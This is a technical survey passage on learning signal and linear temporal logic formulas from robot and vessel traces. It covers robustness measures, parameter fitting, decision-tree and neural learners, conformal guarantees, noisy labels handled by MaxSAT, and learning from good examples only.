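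The parcel robot's distances to the drop-off, measured every two seconds, were 6.0, 4.1, 2.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 metres. The table shows the calculations for two of the formulas from the first section.

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0.5 | −5.5 | −3.6 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| G[0,2] (x < 0.5) | −5.5 | −3.6 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | |

In the first row, F[0,10] (x < 0.5) has the largest robustness, 0.3. Shortening the deadline to six seconds, as in F[0,6] (x < 0.5), lowers it to −0.3. F[0,8] G[0,2] (x < 0.5), which requires the robot to arrive and then stay for two seconds, has a robustness of 0.2. The last cell is empty because the interval runs past the end of the recording. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) cuts such an interval off at the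 last reading, which would give a value of 0.3 based on only one reading.

The measure is *sound*, meaning that a signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. This follows from the rule for each operator, because the smaller of two numbers is positive exactly when both are, the larger is positive exactly when at least one is, and negation flips the sign. A robustness of zero does not determine whether the signal satisfies the formula. At x = 0.5, both x ≤ 0.5 and x < 0.5 have robustness 0, but only x ≤ 0.5 is true. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *TLINet*, count zero as a violation, while Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, count it as satisfaction.

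The size of the robustness value also gives a safe margin for measurement error. If every distance reading above is wrong by less than 0.3 metres, F[0,10] (x < 0.5) is still true, because a minimum or maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its arguments. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves a general version of this. The tolerable error can be larger than the robustness value, though. The formula (x < 0.5) ∨ (x ≥ 0.5) is true of every signal, so no error can make it false, yet at x = 0.49 its robustness is only 0.01.

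### One instant decides the value

Each minimum or maximum returns one of its arguments and discards the others, so the final value comes from one inequality at one time. Suppose a second robot records 6.0, 4.1, 2.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Its robustness for F[0,10] (x < 0.5) is also 0.3, although the first robot satisfied x < 0.5 at two readings and the second only at the last.

The same thing happens between the clauses of a formula. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) gives an example in which a robot's position must exceed 5 and its battery level must exceed 30. At position 6, the robustness is 1 for every battery level from 31 to 100. This is partly because position runs from 0 to 10 and battery level from 0 to 100. Dividing each margin by its variable's range helps a little. The position margin becomes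 0.1, so the battery level now affects the robustness up to 40, but not above.

Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. It slows a learner that improves its guess by small steps. If two clauses both stand at −1, raising one of them to −0.5 leaves the robustness at −1, and the learner sees no progress. Li and colleagues describe the same problem from the side of neural networks, where the standard measure produces so many zero gradients that training slows or stops. (A gradient records how much the output changes with each adjustable number.)

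### Averaged and smoothed versions

Most of the alternatives keep the recursion but replace the minimum and maximum with other functions. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) presents several of them together in this form.

The obvious replacement is the average, but a plain average isn't sound. If a robot's margins under a speed limit are 3, 3 and −1, they average 1.67, although the robot broke the limit. Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this by treating satisfied and violated formulas separately. They first scale all signals to the range from −1 to 1. For "and" and "always", the rule is:

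- If all the margins are positive, add 1 to each, take the geometric mean, and subtract 1.
- Otherwise, replace the positive margins by 0 and take the ordinary average.

"Or" and "eventually" use the same rules with the roles of positive and negative margins swapped. This version is sound because its sign always agrees with that of the standard measure, and it can separate signals that the standard measure scores the same. Under "and", margins of 0.2 and 1 give 0.55, while margins of 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.2. The standard measure gives 0.2 in both cases. For "eventually above 0.5 within steps 1 to 4", a signal that stays 0.5 above the threshold throughout scores 0.5, and one that rises above the threshold at only one step, by 0.5, scores 0.125.

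Mehdipour and colleagues tested how their measure affects control by planning one route that maximised it and another that maximised a smoothed version of the standard measure. They then added random noise to the steering commands in 100 simulations. The first plan failed its formula 41% of the time and the second 58%. But under their measure, "eventually" rewards a robot for arriving early and staying long, which the formula doesn't require. The score for "and" is also discontinuous. With one margin fixed at 1, it approaches √2 − 1, about 0.41, as the other margin falls towards 0, then drops to 0 when that margin reaches 0.

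The jump may matter in practice. Varnai and Dimarogonas trained a simulated robot to visit two regions repeatedly, with 25 runs per setting. When the robot got a weak hint about the route, every run with the standard measure found a feasible solution, compared with 28% of runs with the averaged measure. They suspect that their learning algorithm handles the jump poorly and that the averaged measure gives too much credit for progress on only one clause.

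Smoothing replaces the maximum with a function that has a useful gradient everywhere. A common choice for the maximum of m numbers is (1/β) ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₘ)), which gets closer to the true maximum as β increases. This function always overestimates the maximum, by up to ln(m)/β. For example, if a signal has two margins of −0.1 under "eventually", the smoothed value with β = 1 is 0.59, so the signal appears to satisfy a formula it violates. With β = 10, the value is −0.03, which has the correct sign. Requiring the smoothed value to exceed the largest possible error prevents such mistakes, but it can also reject signals that satisfy the formula.

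One can also choose approximations that err in only one direction. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) approximates both the minimum and the maximum with functions that never exceed the true value. A positive score therefore guarantees that the signal satisfies the formula, which is what a planner needs, but a negative score can occur whether or not the signal satisfies it. This is a drawback for a learner that has to sort signals into two classes.

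Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no "and" can be sound, smooth everywhere, and *idempotent*, meaning that combining a value with itself returns that value. When one margin is 0 and the other is positive, the result must change sign as the first margin does, so by continuity it is 0. Starting with both margins at 0, raising either one alone therefore leaves the result at 0. If the function is smooth, raising both by a tiny amount ε then has no first-order effect, but idempotence requires the result to be exactly ε.

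Their version takes a weighted average that favours the smallest margins, and it is smooth except where two clauses tie or nearly tie for the minimum. In the two-region task, using it satisfied the formula 20–25% sooner than using the standard measure. However, improving a clause can lower the score. If one margin stays at −1 while the other rises from −1, the score improves and then falls back towards −1.

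Another variant, weighted STL, multiplies the values of clauses and time steps by positive weights, which Karagulle and colleagues fit to people's choices (described in a later section). They prove that the weights never change the sign of the robustness. For learning from labels, the sign matters most, since an STL classifier labels a signal "good" when its robustness is positive.

### Fitting the numbers in a fixed shape

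In 2011, Eugene Asarin, Donzé, Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced parametric STL, in which some thresholds or times in a formula are unknowns. A person supplies the template, and the learner finds values for the unknowns that make the formula consistent with the sample.

In one example, the template is G (v ≤ c), which means "the speed is always at most c". Two good trips peak at 4 and 5 metres per second, and two bad ones at 7 and 9. The robustness of each trip is c minus its peak speed.

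| c | Good, peak 4 | Good, peak 5 | Bad, peak 7 | Bad, peak 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

At c = 5 the trip that peaks at 5 is just within the limit, and at c = 7 so is the bad trip that peaks at 7. Every c from 5 up to but not including 7 therefore separates the trips. They are all equally consistent, but c = 6 leaves the widest margin. There, every speed reading could be off by anything less than 1 without changing the label of any trip. (Without the two bad trips, every c from 5 upwards would fit, a difficulty for a later section.)

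#### Adding a time bound

Now let the template be G[0,τ] (v ≤ c), "the speed is at most c for the first τ seconds", with both τ and c unknown. Suppose the readings, one per second from 0 to 5, are:

- good trips: 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4
- bad trips: 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 6 and 3, 5, 7, 9, 8, 6

A trip satisfies the formula exactly when its highest speed up to τ is at most c.

| τ | Highest so far, good trips | Highest so far, bad trips | Values of c that separate them |
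|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | none |
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 5 | 2 ≤ c < 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | 5 and 7 | 3 ≤ c < 5 |
| 3 | 4 and 4 | 6 and 9 | 4 ≤ c < 6 |
| 4 or 5 | 4 and 5 | 7 and 9 | 5 ≤ c < 7 |

The two parameters trade off against each other, so a shorter window works if the limit is lower. "At most 3 for the first second" and "at most 6 for the first five seconds" are both consistent with the data, and both have a margin of 1, so they tie under the widest-margin rule. But a robot that stays under 3 for the first second and then exceeds 6 before five seconds have passed would satisfy the first formula and violate the second. Robustness measures slack in speed only. Researchers have also defined *time robustness*, which measures slack in timing, but the person who set the task still has to say which kind matters.

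#### Why monotone parameters are easy

In this template, raising c can only make a false formula true, and raising τ can only make a true formula false. Such parameters are *monotone*. Asarin and colleagues showed how to use this property. If a trip violates the formula at τ = 3 and c = 5, it also violates it whenever τ ≥ 3 and c ≤ 5, so one evaluation settles a whole region of the (τ, c) plane. For a fixed τ, the learner can repeatedly halve the range of c to find where a trip switches from violating the formula to satisfying it. Ten evaluations narrow a range of 10 metres per second to about 0.01. Repeating this for several values of τ traces a boundary for each trip. A consistent pair (τ, c) lies on the satisfying side of every good trip's boundary and on the violating side of every bad trip's.

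Satisfaction isn't monotone in the start time τ of a sliding window. For the last trip in the list, G[τ,τ+1] (v ≤ 8) is true at τ = 1, false at τ = 2 and true again at τ = 4, so testing one value of τ doesn't determine the result at others. The learner then has to use a grid or a general-purpose numerical search, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of unknowns.

### Decision trees of simple formulas

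If the user doesn't know the formula's structure, the learner has to find that too. Researchers have compared many such learners on one synthetic dataset of ship movements. Each signal gives a vessel's x and y position at 61 time steps. Normal vessels sail from the open sea straight to the harbour. Abnormal ones either veer towards an island before going to the harbour, or approach the island and return to sea.

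Giuseppe Bombara and colleagues proposed decision trees for this problem in 2016. Each inner node of their tree tests a very simple formula, such as F[a,b] (x < c) or G[a,b] (y > c), and the procedure is greedy:

1. For each simple template, search numerically for the times and the threshold that best split the signals at this node into good and bad.
2. Put the best formula at the node, and send the signals that satisfy it to one branch and the rest to the other.
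3. Repeat on each branch until its signals almost all have the same label or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

The finished tree turns into a single formula in the same way as Neider and Gavran's LTL trees, but its tests come from a numerical search at each node instead of a SAT solver.

Bombara and colleagues reported misclassifying 0.7% of signals in the ship data. *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (2017) reran their code and got 1.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which is consistent with the original figure.

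The weakness of decision trees is that they can produce long formulas, because every path repeats the tests above it. For example, if each internal node of a complete tree of depth 2 tests one inequality under F or G and half the leaves are "good", the formula has the form (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃). It contains 11 nodes, counting an inequality as one node and writing ¬G (y > c) as F (y ≤ c). The formula has 35 nodes at depth 3 and 95 at depth 4.

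Later work tries to keep the trees small. *Inference and synthesis of temporal logic properties for autonomous systems* (Aasi, 2024) combines several such trees by weighted voting, and each new tree focuses on the signals that earlier trees misclassified. Aasi's second method predicts the label while the signal is still arriving. On the ship data, it learns separate formulas for several prefixes of the signal, including the first 20 and first 28 steps, and combines their predictions.

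*Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024) avoids greedy tree building. A greedy learner picks the root before choosing the nodes below it, so it may need a deeper tree than necessary. This method instead chooses all the nodes together by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find the best tree of a given depth. On the ship data it used a tree of depth 2, part of which turned out to be redundant. Such programs become slow as the sample and the tree grow. Li and colleagues give this as a general drawback of tree methods and a reason to use neural networks.

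### Enumerating and evolving shapes

The other direct approach is to try templates from smallest to largest and fit the parameters in each one. Sara Mohammadinejad, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and colleagues published such a learner in 2020. For each template, it uses the monotone boundaries described above to look for parameter values that misclassify few enough signals. It stops at the first template that succeeds, which keeps the formula short.

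For small formulas, the main obstacle is finding the time bounds and thresholds, rather than enumerating the possible shapes. With two signals x and y, an inequality can take four forms (at most or at least, for each signal). Using only F, G, ∧ and ∨, there are 4 templates (formulas with the numbers left blank) of size 1, 48 of size 3 and 1,344 of size 5. But a template of size 5 such as G[a,b] (y > c) ∧ F[d,e] (x < f) has four unknown time bounds and two unknown thresholds, so the learner has to search a six-dimensional space before it can reject the template.

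Skipping duplicate templates therefore saves a lot of work. The GPU learner for LTLf found duplicates by comparing truth tables, but a template with unknown parameters has no single truth table. Mohammadinejad and colleagues compare templates on a small set of signals and parameter values, and drop one that gives the same robustness as another. This test is approximate because two templates can agree on the chosen signals and values but differ elsewhere, so the search could in principle discard a template it needed.

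*A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* samples formula shapes instead of listing them. It keeps a population of formulas, recombines and mutates the better ones, and tunes the numbers in each new formula with a separate optimiser. It misclassified no signals on the ship data. An earlier method by the same group misclassified about half of the validation signals, no better than guessing, so success here depended on the details of the search. A genetic search does not guarantee that it will find the smallest formula, or even a consistent one.

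### Networks that become formulas

A neural network can adjust shape and numbers at the same time if each of its layers computes the robustness of one kind of operator. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) trained a network of this kind on the ship data and obtained

G[9,14] (y > 23.37) ∧ F[60,60] (x < 27.96)

This formula has five nodes, misclassified no signals and took 12 seconds to learn. The paper reports that Aasi's voting trees took 150 times as long, about half an hour, and that an online learner took 80 times as long and misclassified 8.85%. The formula is easy to read. The vessels start on the right of the map, so the second clause, which requires a small x at the last step, rules out those that go back to sea. The first clause then has to rule out those that veer towards the island. Since F[60,60] covers a single step,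 G[60,60] would mean the same.

TLINet is the successor from the same group, and it also learns which operators to use. Its layers hold three kinds of module.

A predicate module computes the margin of a linear inequality on the signal and learns the coefficients. For speed below c, it learns c.

A temporal module learns an interval and the choice between F and G. It computes κ · max(κ · r) over the robustness values r in the interval, where κ is 1 or −1. This gives the maximum (F) when κ = 1 and the minimum (G) when κ = −1. Two numbers define the interval, however long the signal is. Time steps have weight 1 inside the interval and 0 outside it, with a short ramp at each end so that training can shift the ends gradually.

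A Boolean module chooses between ∧ and ∨ in the same way and learns which subformulas to include. Each subformula has a probability of inclusion, and the module can use the expected maximum robustness over all possible selections. Sorting the subformulas from highest to lowest robustness makes this quick to compute. For robustness values of 0.8 and 0.3 with inclusion probabilities of 0.5 and 1, the expected maximum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55.

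Ordinary smoothing of the maximum over time can give the robustness the wrong sign. Li and colleagues give the example of F[1,4] (s > 1) with margins of 0.1, −0.1, −1 and −2 at steps 1 to 4, where the true robustness is 0.1. A softmax, which here is an average that gives larger margins larger weights, returns −0.246 at β = 1 because the two lowest margins pull it down. TLINet first divides the margins by the absolute value of the largest, which gives 1, −1, −10 and −20. The two lowest margins then get almost no weight, and the result is 0.076, which has the right sign. Li and colleagues prove that the sign is always right if two settings of TLINet's function are large enough for the length of the signal.

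The averaged choice of subformulas has no such unconditional guarantee. Suppose two subformulas under ∨ have robustness 0.8 and −0.3, and training has given them inclusion probabilities 0.4 and 1. The expected maximum is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.14, so the network accepts the signal. Rounding the probabilities keeps only the second subformula, and the resulting formula rejects the signal. The LTL networks in the previous section failed in the same way. TLINet adds a penalty p(1 − p) for each probability p. The penalty is zero only when p is 0 or 1, so training pushes the probabilities towards those values, which rounding doesn't change. If every probability reaches 0 or 1, the network and the formula agree exactly.

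Training minimises a loss that depends on the product of the label (1 or −1) and the robustness. One choice is the exponential loss, e to the power of minus this product. For the four trips and the template G (v ≤ c), it is smallest at c ≈ 6.09, slightly above the widest-margin value of 6, because the good trips' peaks (4 and 5) are closer together than the bad trips' (7 and 9) and pull c upwards slightly more. The alternative is a hinge loss, which favours a wide margin directly and gives c = 6 here unless the weight on the margin is very large. A penalty on the number of included subformulas encourages short formulas. In one illustration, a five-layer network with several modules per layer reduces to G[0,10] F[3,7] (x < −0.7).

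Earlier networks learned less of the formula. According to Li and colleagues, some learned only weights or thresholds for a structure that the user had fixed, and their smoothing was not sound. Another used the averaged measure of Mehdipour and colleagues, which kept the sign correct but limited the network to small datasets, and it chose the time intervals with a separate, uninterpretable network. TLINet can't express the until operator U, and the user sets the number and order of its layers, which limits the formula structures it can find.

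Li and colleagues also report zero error for TLINet on the ship data. This is now weak evidence about which learner is better, because at least three methods have reached zero error, the data are synthetic, and a formula with five nodes is enough. Each comparison also comes from the inventors of the newer method.

### Attaching a guarantee to the label

Recent work has concentrated on how far to trust a learned formula. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) combines STL learning with conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of labels instead of one. In the basic form of conformal prediction, the user sets some labelled signals aside and scores how badly the classifier fits each one, for example by the signal's robustness with the sign adjusted to the label. These scores determine a threshold, and the method excludes any label that fits a new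 signal worse than the threshold allows. The set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, if new signals come from the same source as those set aside.

That condition often fails when a robot moves to a new building. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) addresses changes in the signals between training and use, with TLINet as its learner. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) applies the idea to the formulas themselves. Its method generates candidate formulas one after another from performance measurements of a communication network and uses statistical tests to calibrate the procedure.

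Basic conformal prediction can meet its coverage guarantee even when the learned formula is poor, by often returning both "good" and "bad". The size of the label sets is therefore more informative about the formula than their coverage is. Even small sets don't show that the formula means what the person had in mind. If no trip ever peaked between 5 and 7, for example, any c in that range would label new trips equally reliably.

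## Wrong labels and missing bad examples

Most of the learners described so far need both good and bad traces, with correct labels. Real samples often have wrong labels or lack bad traces. People mislabel traces, sensors record them wrongly, and some bad behaviour, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, is too dangerous to cause on purpose.

### What one wrong label does

Suppose the rule is F d, "deliver at some point", and the sample contains all eight three-step traces over the single proposition d. The seven that contain a delivery are good. If the person wrongly labels ∅ ; {d} ; ∅ as bad, F d no longer fits the labels, and the smallest formula that does has five nodes instead of two. One such formula is d ∨ X X d, "deliver at the first step or the third", which doesn't describe a sensible task.

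In longer traces, the exception makes the formula even larger. F, G and U can't count steps, so a formula that rejects a lone delivery at step 5 but accepts one at step 6 needs nested X's to count from the start or end of the trace. If the sample contains the same trace with opposite labels, no formula is consistent with it.

In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021) measured how wrong labels affect Neider and Gavran's SAT learner. They generated 148 samples of 12 to 1,000 traces from common LTL patterns, then flipped up to 5% of the labels in each. With a limit of 900 seconds, the learner timed out on 36 of the clean samples and 124 of the noisy ones. The formulas it returned grew from an average of 3.76 distinct subformulas to 5.96.

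### Letting the learner overrule some labels

Gaglione and colleagues replace the requirement of consistency with a limit on the loss, which is the fraction of traces that a formula misclassifies. The user chooses a threshold κ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm returns a smallest formula whose loss is at most κ.

The search uses a MaxSAT solver. In the weighted version of MaxSAT that they use, some constraints are hard, meaning that the solver must satisfy them, and the others are soft and carry weights. The solver satisfies all the hard constraints and as much soft weight as possible. The encoding is the one that the SAT learner uses, divided as follows:

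- The constraints that make the variables describe a well-formed formula are hard. So are the constraints that compute its truth value at each step of each trace.
- The constraints that compare the formula's value at step 0 with the trace's label are soft. Each has weight 1/|S|, where |S| is here the number of traces in the sample.

The satisfied soft weight is therefore 1 minus the loss. Like the SAT learner, the algorithm tries sizes 1, 2, 3, ..., but stops as soon as this weight reaches 1 − κ.

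In the example with eight traces, the only candidate of size 1 is d, which misclassifies two traces, for a loss of 0.25. At size 2, F d misclassifies only the trace with the wrong label, for a loss of 0.125. The algorithm returns F d when κ = 0.125, but when κ = 0.25 it stops at d, "deliver at the first step", which is wrong. The user has to guess the rate of labelling errors, and too high a guess lets the learner ignore correct labels too.

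| Learner | Timeouts, clean | Average size, clean | Timeouts, noisy | Average size, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 36 | 3.76 | 124 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.001 | 47 | 3.47 | 130 | 4.89 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 2.86 | 87 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 2.59 | 40 | 2.54 |

At κ = 0.001 the learner has to fit nearly every label, and it is slower than the SAT learner because SAT solvers are built for that problem. Larger thresholds save time mainly because the search stops at a smaller formula size. Gaglione and colleagues find no gain in speed when both learners return formulas of the same size.

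The formula sizes in the clean columns are a reason for caution. Every label in a clean sample is correct, so any formula smaller than the smallest consistent one must misclassify some traces. The experiment measured time and size but did not check whether the learned formula matched the one that generated the traces.

Unbalanced samples cause another problem. If a sample has one good trace and 99 bad ones, the formula "false" has a loss of only 0.01. When Gaglione and colleagues built decision trees from MaxSAT formulas, they solved this problem by giving the good and bad traces half of the total weight each. The trees are faster to learn but larger. In its fastest setting, the tree method timed out on only 38 noisy samples, but its formulas had 57 distinct subformulas on average.

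Other learners can also tolerate wrong labels. Neider and Roy list Scarlet and the GPU learner among them, and expect that most methods based on constraint solvers could too if the solver allows soft constraints. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022), a short overview, describes the same approach for STL.

### When the recording itself is wrong

MaxSAT learning allows for wrong labels but assumes that the traces are correct. If the parcel detector misses a delivery, the trace may be wrong even though the label is right. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) addresses this case.

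They measure the difference between two traces of equal length by the Hamming distance, here the number of propositions whose values differ, summed over all steps. For each recorded trace, the learner considers the group of all traces within distance k of it, where the user supplies the bound k. With k = 1, the group of {p} ; {d} contains five traces: the trace itself, ∅ ; {d}, {p, d} ; {d}, {p} ; {p, d} and {p} ; ∅.

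A formula fits a good recording if it is true of at least one trace in the group, and it fits a bad recording if it is false of at least one. To encode this, the learner gives each trace t in each group a variable z(t), which is 1 if the learner selects that trace as a possible true version of the recording. A hard constraint requires the formula to classify every selected trace correctly. Each recording then adds the following penalty, where the product runs over its group:

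(1/|S|) · ∏ (1 − z(t))

The penalty is 1/|S| if the learner selects nothing from the group and 0 otherwise. Minimising the sum of these penalties is a pseudo-Boolean optimisation problem, in which the variables are true or false but the quantity to minimise is a number. As before, the user sets a threshold κ on the total.

The groups grow quickly with k. A ten-step trace over three propositions has 31 traces in its group for k = 1 and 31,931 for k = 4, and the encoding needs truth values for each of them.

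The condition is also weak. If k = 1, the only good trace is {p} ; {d} and the only bad one is {p} ; ∅, then the formula p is true of both traces and can't separate them. It still fits both groups, because it is true of the good trace and false of ∅ ; ∅, which is one change away from the bad trace. A larger k makes it easier for a very short formula to fit.

Fahim and colleagues compared their method with the MaxSAT learner, both in its original form and in a modified form that lets the user require the formula to mention certain propositions. One test used an air-conditioning rule, G ((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), which means that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of the four noise settings, the new method returned G (AC → occupied). As Fahim and colleagues acknowledge, this reverses the rule's direction and omits the temperature and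 the delay. In the fourth setting, the method returned a complicated formula that does not resemble the rule. The modified MaxSAT learner also found G (AC → occupied) in one setting and found related formulas in the others.

Fahim and colleagues ran a second test on six common patterns, and no learner recovered any of them exactly. They report that their method recovered part of the temporal structure in five. But in four cases, its formula was equivalent to the one from the modified MaxSAT learner. For instance, one learner returned ¬x₀ U x₁ and the other (x₀ → x₁) U x₁, which mean the same thing because before the first x₁ the implication can hold only if x₀ is false. The new method took up to 73 seconds, and the modified MaxSAT learner took at most 6. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary. They judged similarity by reading the formulas and left a formal distance measure for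 future work. The evidence so far suggests that much of the gain over the original MaxSAT learner comes from telling the learner which propositions matter.

### Good traces only: the strongest short formula

If every trace in the sample is good, the smallest consistent formula is "true", which every trace satisfies. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that, for classes of models that include LTLf formulas, no method is guaranteed to eventually identify the right model from positive examples alone. A learner therefore needs another assumption to make up for the missing bad traces.

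Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, look for the strongest formula within a size bound. They adapt this criterion from work by Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko on learning automata. One formula is stronger than another if every trace that satisfies it also satisfies the other, but not the reverse. Given a set of good traces and a bound n, the learner must return a formula φ such that:

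- every good trace satisfies φ;
- φ has at most n distinct subformulas;
- no formula that meets these two conditions is stronger than φ.

The bound is needed because, without it, the strongest formula accepts only the traces in the sample. Even with the bound, the answer is often not unique. For example, with n = 2 and the good traces {p} ; {d} and {p} ; ∅ ; {d}, the formulas p, ¬d and F d all qualify, because none of them implies another.

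One of their algorithms finds such a formula by generating its own negative traces. It starts with φ = true and an empty set N of negative traces, and then repeats these steps:

1. Ask a solver for a new formula ψ within the size bound that every good trace satisfies and every trace in N violates.
2. If ψ means the same as φ, discard ψ.
3. If ψ is stronger than φ, find a trace that satisfies φ but not ψ, add it to N, and replace φ with ψ.
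4. Otherwise, find a trace that satisfies ψ but not φ, and add it to N.

The algorithm stops when the solver finds no new formula. Every trace in N violates the current φ, so it also violates any stronger formula. The algorithm therefore never rules out a stronger formula by mistake.

In the example with n = 2, suppose the solver first proposes F d. This is stronger than "true", so the algorithm keeps F d and adds a trace with no delivery, say the single step ∅. If the solver then proposes p, which is not stronger than F d, the algorithm adds the single step {p}, which rules out both p and ¬d. The algorithm eventually returns F d. If the solver had proposed p first, the algorithm would have returned p. The traces in N only help the search, and nobody has judged them to be bad.

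A faster variant also encodes an unknown trace that satisfies φ and violates ψ, so the solver never returns a formula that is weaker than the current one. With n = 10, the guarantee holds only if this trace can have up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps. Roy and colleagues limit it to eight, so their variant loses the guarantee.

They tested both algorithms on 12 common patterns, each with 10,000 good traces of ten steps, and n = 10. On average, the faster variant took about a third as long as the basic loop. Its formula was at least as strong as the true one in five of the 12 cases, compared with three for the basic loop. In the remaining cases, the learned formula allowed some traces that the true formula excludes. A learned formula may also be too strong and forbid good behaviour, and these counts don't show how often that happened.

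Roy and colleagues also ran the algorithms on traces of a simulated drone. One learned formula, G (x₂ → x₃), means that every change in yaw (the direction the drone points) comes with a change in roll (its sideways tilt). This may be a rule the drone should follow, or only a pattern its controller happens to produce. The criterion doesn't distinguish between the two, because it counts any behaviour as bad if a short formula can exclude it without excluding a good trace.

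### Good signals only: tight thresholds

The numbers in an STL template have the same problem. In the earlier speed example, every limit c from 5 upwards fits if there are no examples of bad trips. Maximising robustness doesn't help, because robustness grows without bound as c increases.

*TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and Seshia, 2019) learns STL formulas from positive examples using a tightness metric, which favours formulas that the examples only just satisfy. In the speed example, the tightest limit is c = 5.

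Choosing the tightest c assumes that some of the good signals come close to the limit. The tightest c is the highest speed in the sample, so with accurate readings it can't exceed the true limit and is usually too low. If peak speeds were spread evenly between 0 and the true limit, the tightest c would average two thirds of the limit after two trips and 95% of it after 20. A single faulty speed reading can also make it too high.

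A formula with several unknowns may have several tight answers. The two good trips with readings 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4 tightly satisfy G[0,τ] (v ≤ c) as "at most 2 for one second", "at most 3 for two seconds", "at most 4 for three seconds" and "at most 5 for five seconds". None of these implies another, so tightness alone isn't enough to choose between them.

### Good traces from a near-optimal demonstrator

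A learner can infer more from a good trace if it knows what the demonstrator was trying to minimise. If a robot that prefers short paths makes a detour, something probably prevented it from going straight. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) use this idea in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. In the basic version of their problem, the learner knows the cost function and the structure of the formula, and has to find the parameters of the propositions, such as where a region begins.

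They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every locally optimal solution of a constrained problem must meet under mild assumptions. Suppose a robot's cost is (v − 7)², so it would like to drive at 7 metres per second, and there is an unknown limit v ≤ c. The KKT conditions require a number λ ≥ 0 such that:

- 2(v − 7) + λ = 0
- λ (v − c) = 0

If the robot drives at 5, the first condition gives λ = 4. The second then requires v = c, so the limit is exactly 5. If the robot's preferred speed were 5, the cost would be (v − 5)², λ would be 0, and any limit of 5 or more would fit. A tightness criterion would return 5 in both cases, but the KKT conditions determine the limit only in the first.

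The learner searches for parameters, and multipliers like λ, that satisfy these conditions for every demonstration at once. Chou and colleagues assume that each demonstration's continuous part, the movement, is locally optimal, while its discrete part is feasible but not necessarily optimal. A robot may therefore visit rooms in an inefficient order, as long as it moves efficiently given that order. A relaxed version of the problem allows demonstrations that are only approximately optimal.

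Assuming a near-optimal demonstrator can also make up for missing negative traces. If the demonstrator is close to optimal overall, any behaviour with a much lower cost must violate the formula, or the demonstrator would have chosen it. This inference can fail when the cost function is incomplete. If the robot took a detour to avoid a slippery floor that the cost function omits, the learner will treat that floor as a forbidden region.

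### Good traces compared with chance

Probabilistic methods compare the demonstrations with what the robot would do if it had no goal. Suppose a formula is true of a fraction r of random behaviours, and that a person who pursues it succeeds with probability q but otherwise behaves randomly. If k of m demonstrations satisfy the formula, they are

(q/r)ᵏ · ((1 − q)/(1 − r))ᵐ⁻ᵏ

times as likely under this model as under random behaviour. The formula "true" has r = 1 and q = 1, so it always scores 1 and gains nothing from being consistent.

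For example, take three-step traces in which d is true at each step with probability 1/2 when the robot acts randomly. Then r is 1/2 for the formula d and 7/8 for F d. If five demonstrations satisfy both formulas, the stronger formula, d, scores 2⁵ = 32 and F d scores (8/7)⁵ ≈ 1.95. If one of the five violates d but satisfies F d, setting q to the observed rate of 0.8 gives d a score of 1.6⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.62. That is still higher than F d's score, but with two such violations d would score lower. The score therefore allows for some faulty demonstrations.

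This model follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution closest to random behaviour among all those that satisfy the formula at the observed rate. Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues based a learner on this principle in 2018. Roy and colleagues point out that the learner's search needs the candidate formulas to be ordered by implication in advance, and that this could become a bottleneck for full LTL.

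A Bayesian learner also gives each formula a prior probability, which can favour short or familiar formulas, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that formula. It returns a distribution over formulas instead of a single one. Ankit Shah and colleagues learn from demonstrations in this way. Shah also worked with Joseph Kim, Christian Muise and others on a Bayesian learner for noisy samples, which Gaglione and colleagues include among the methods that require templates.

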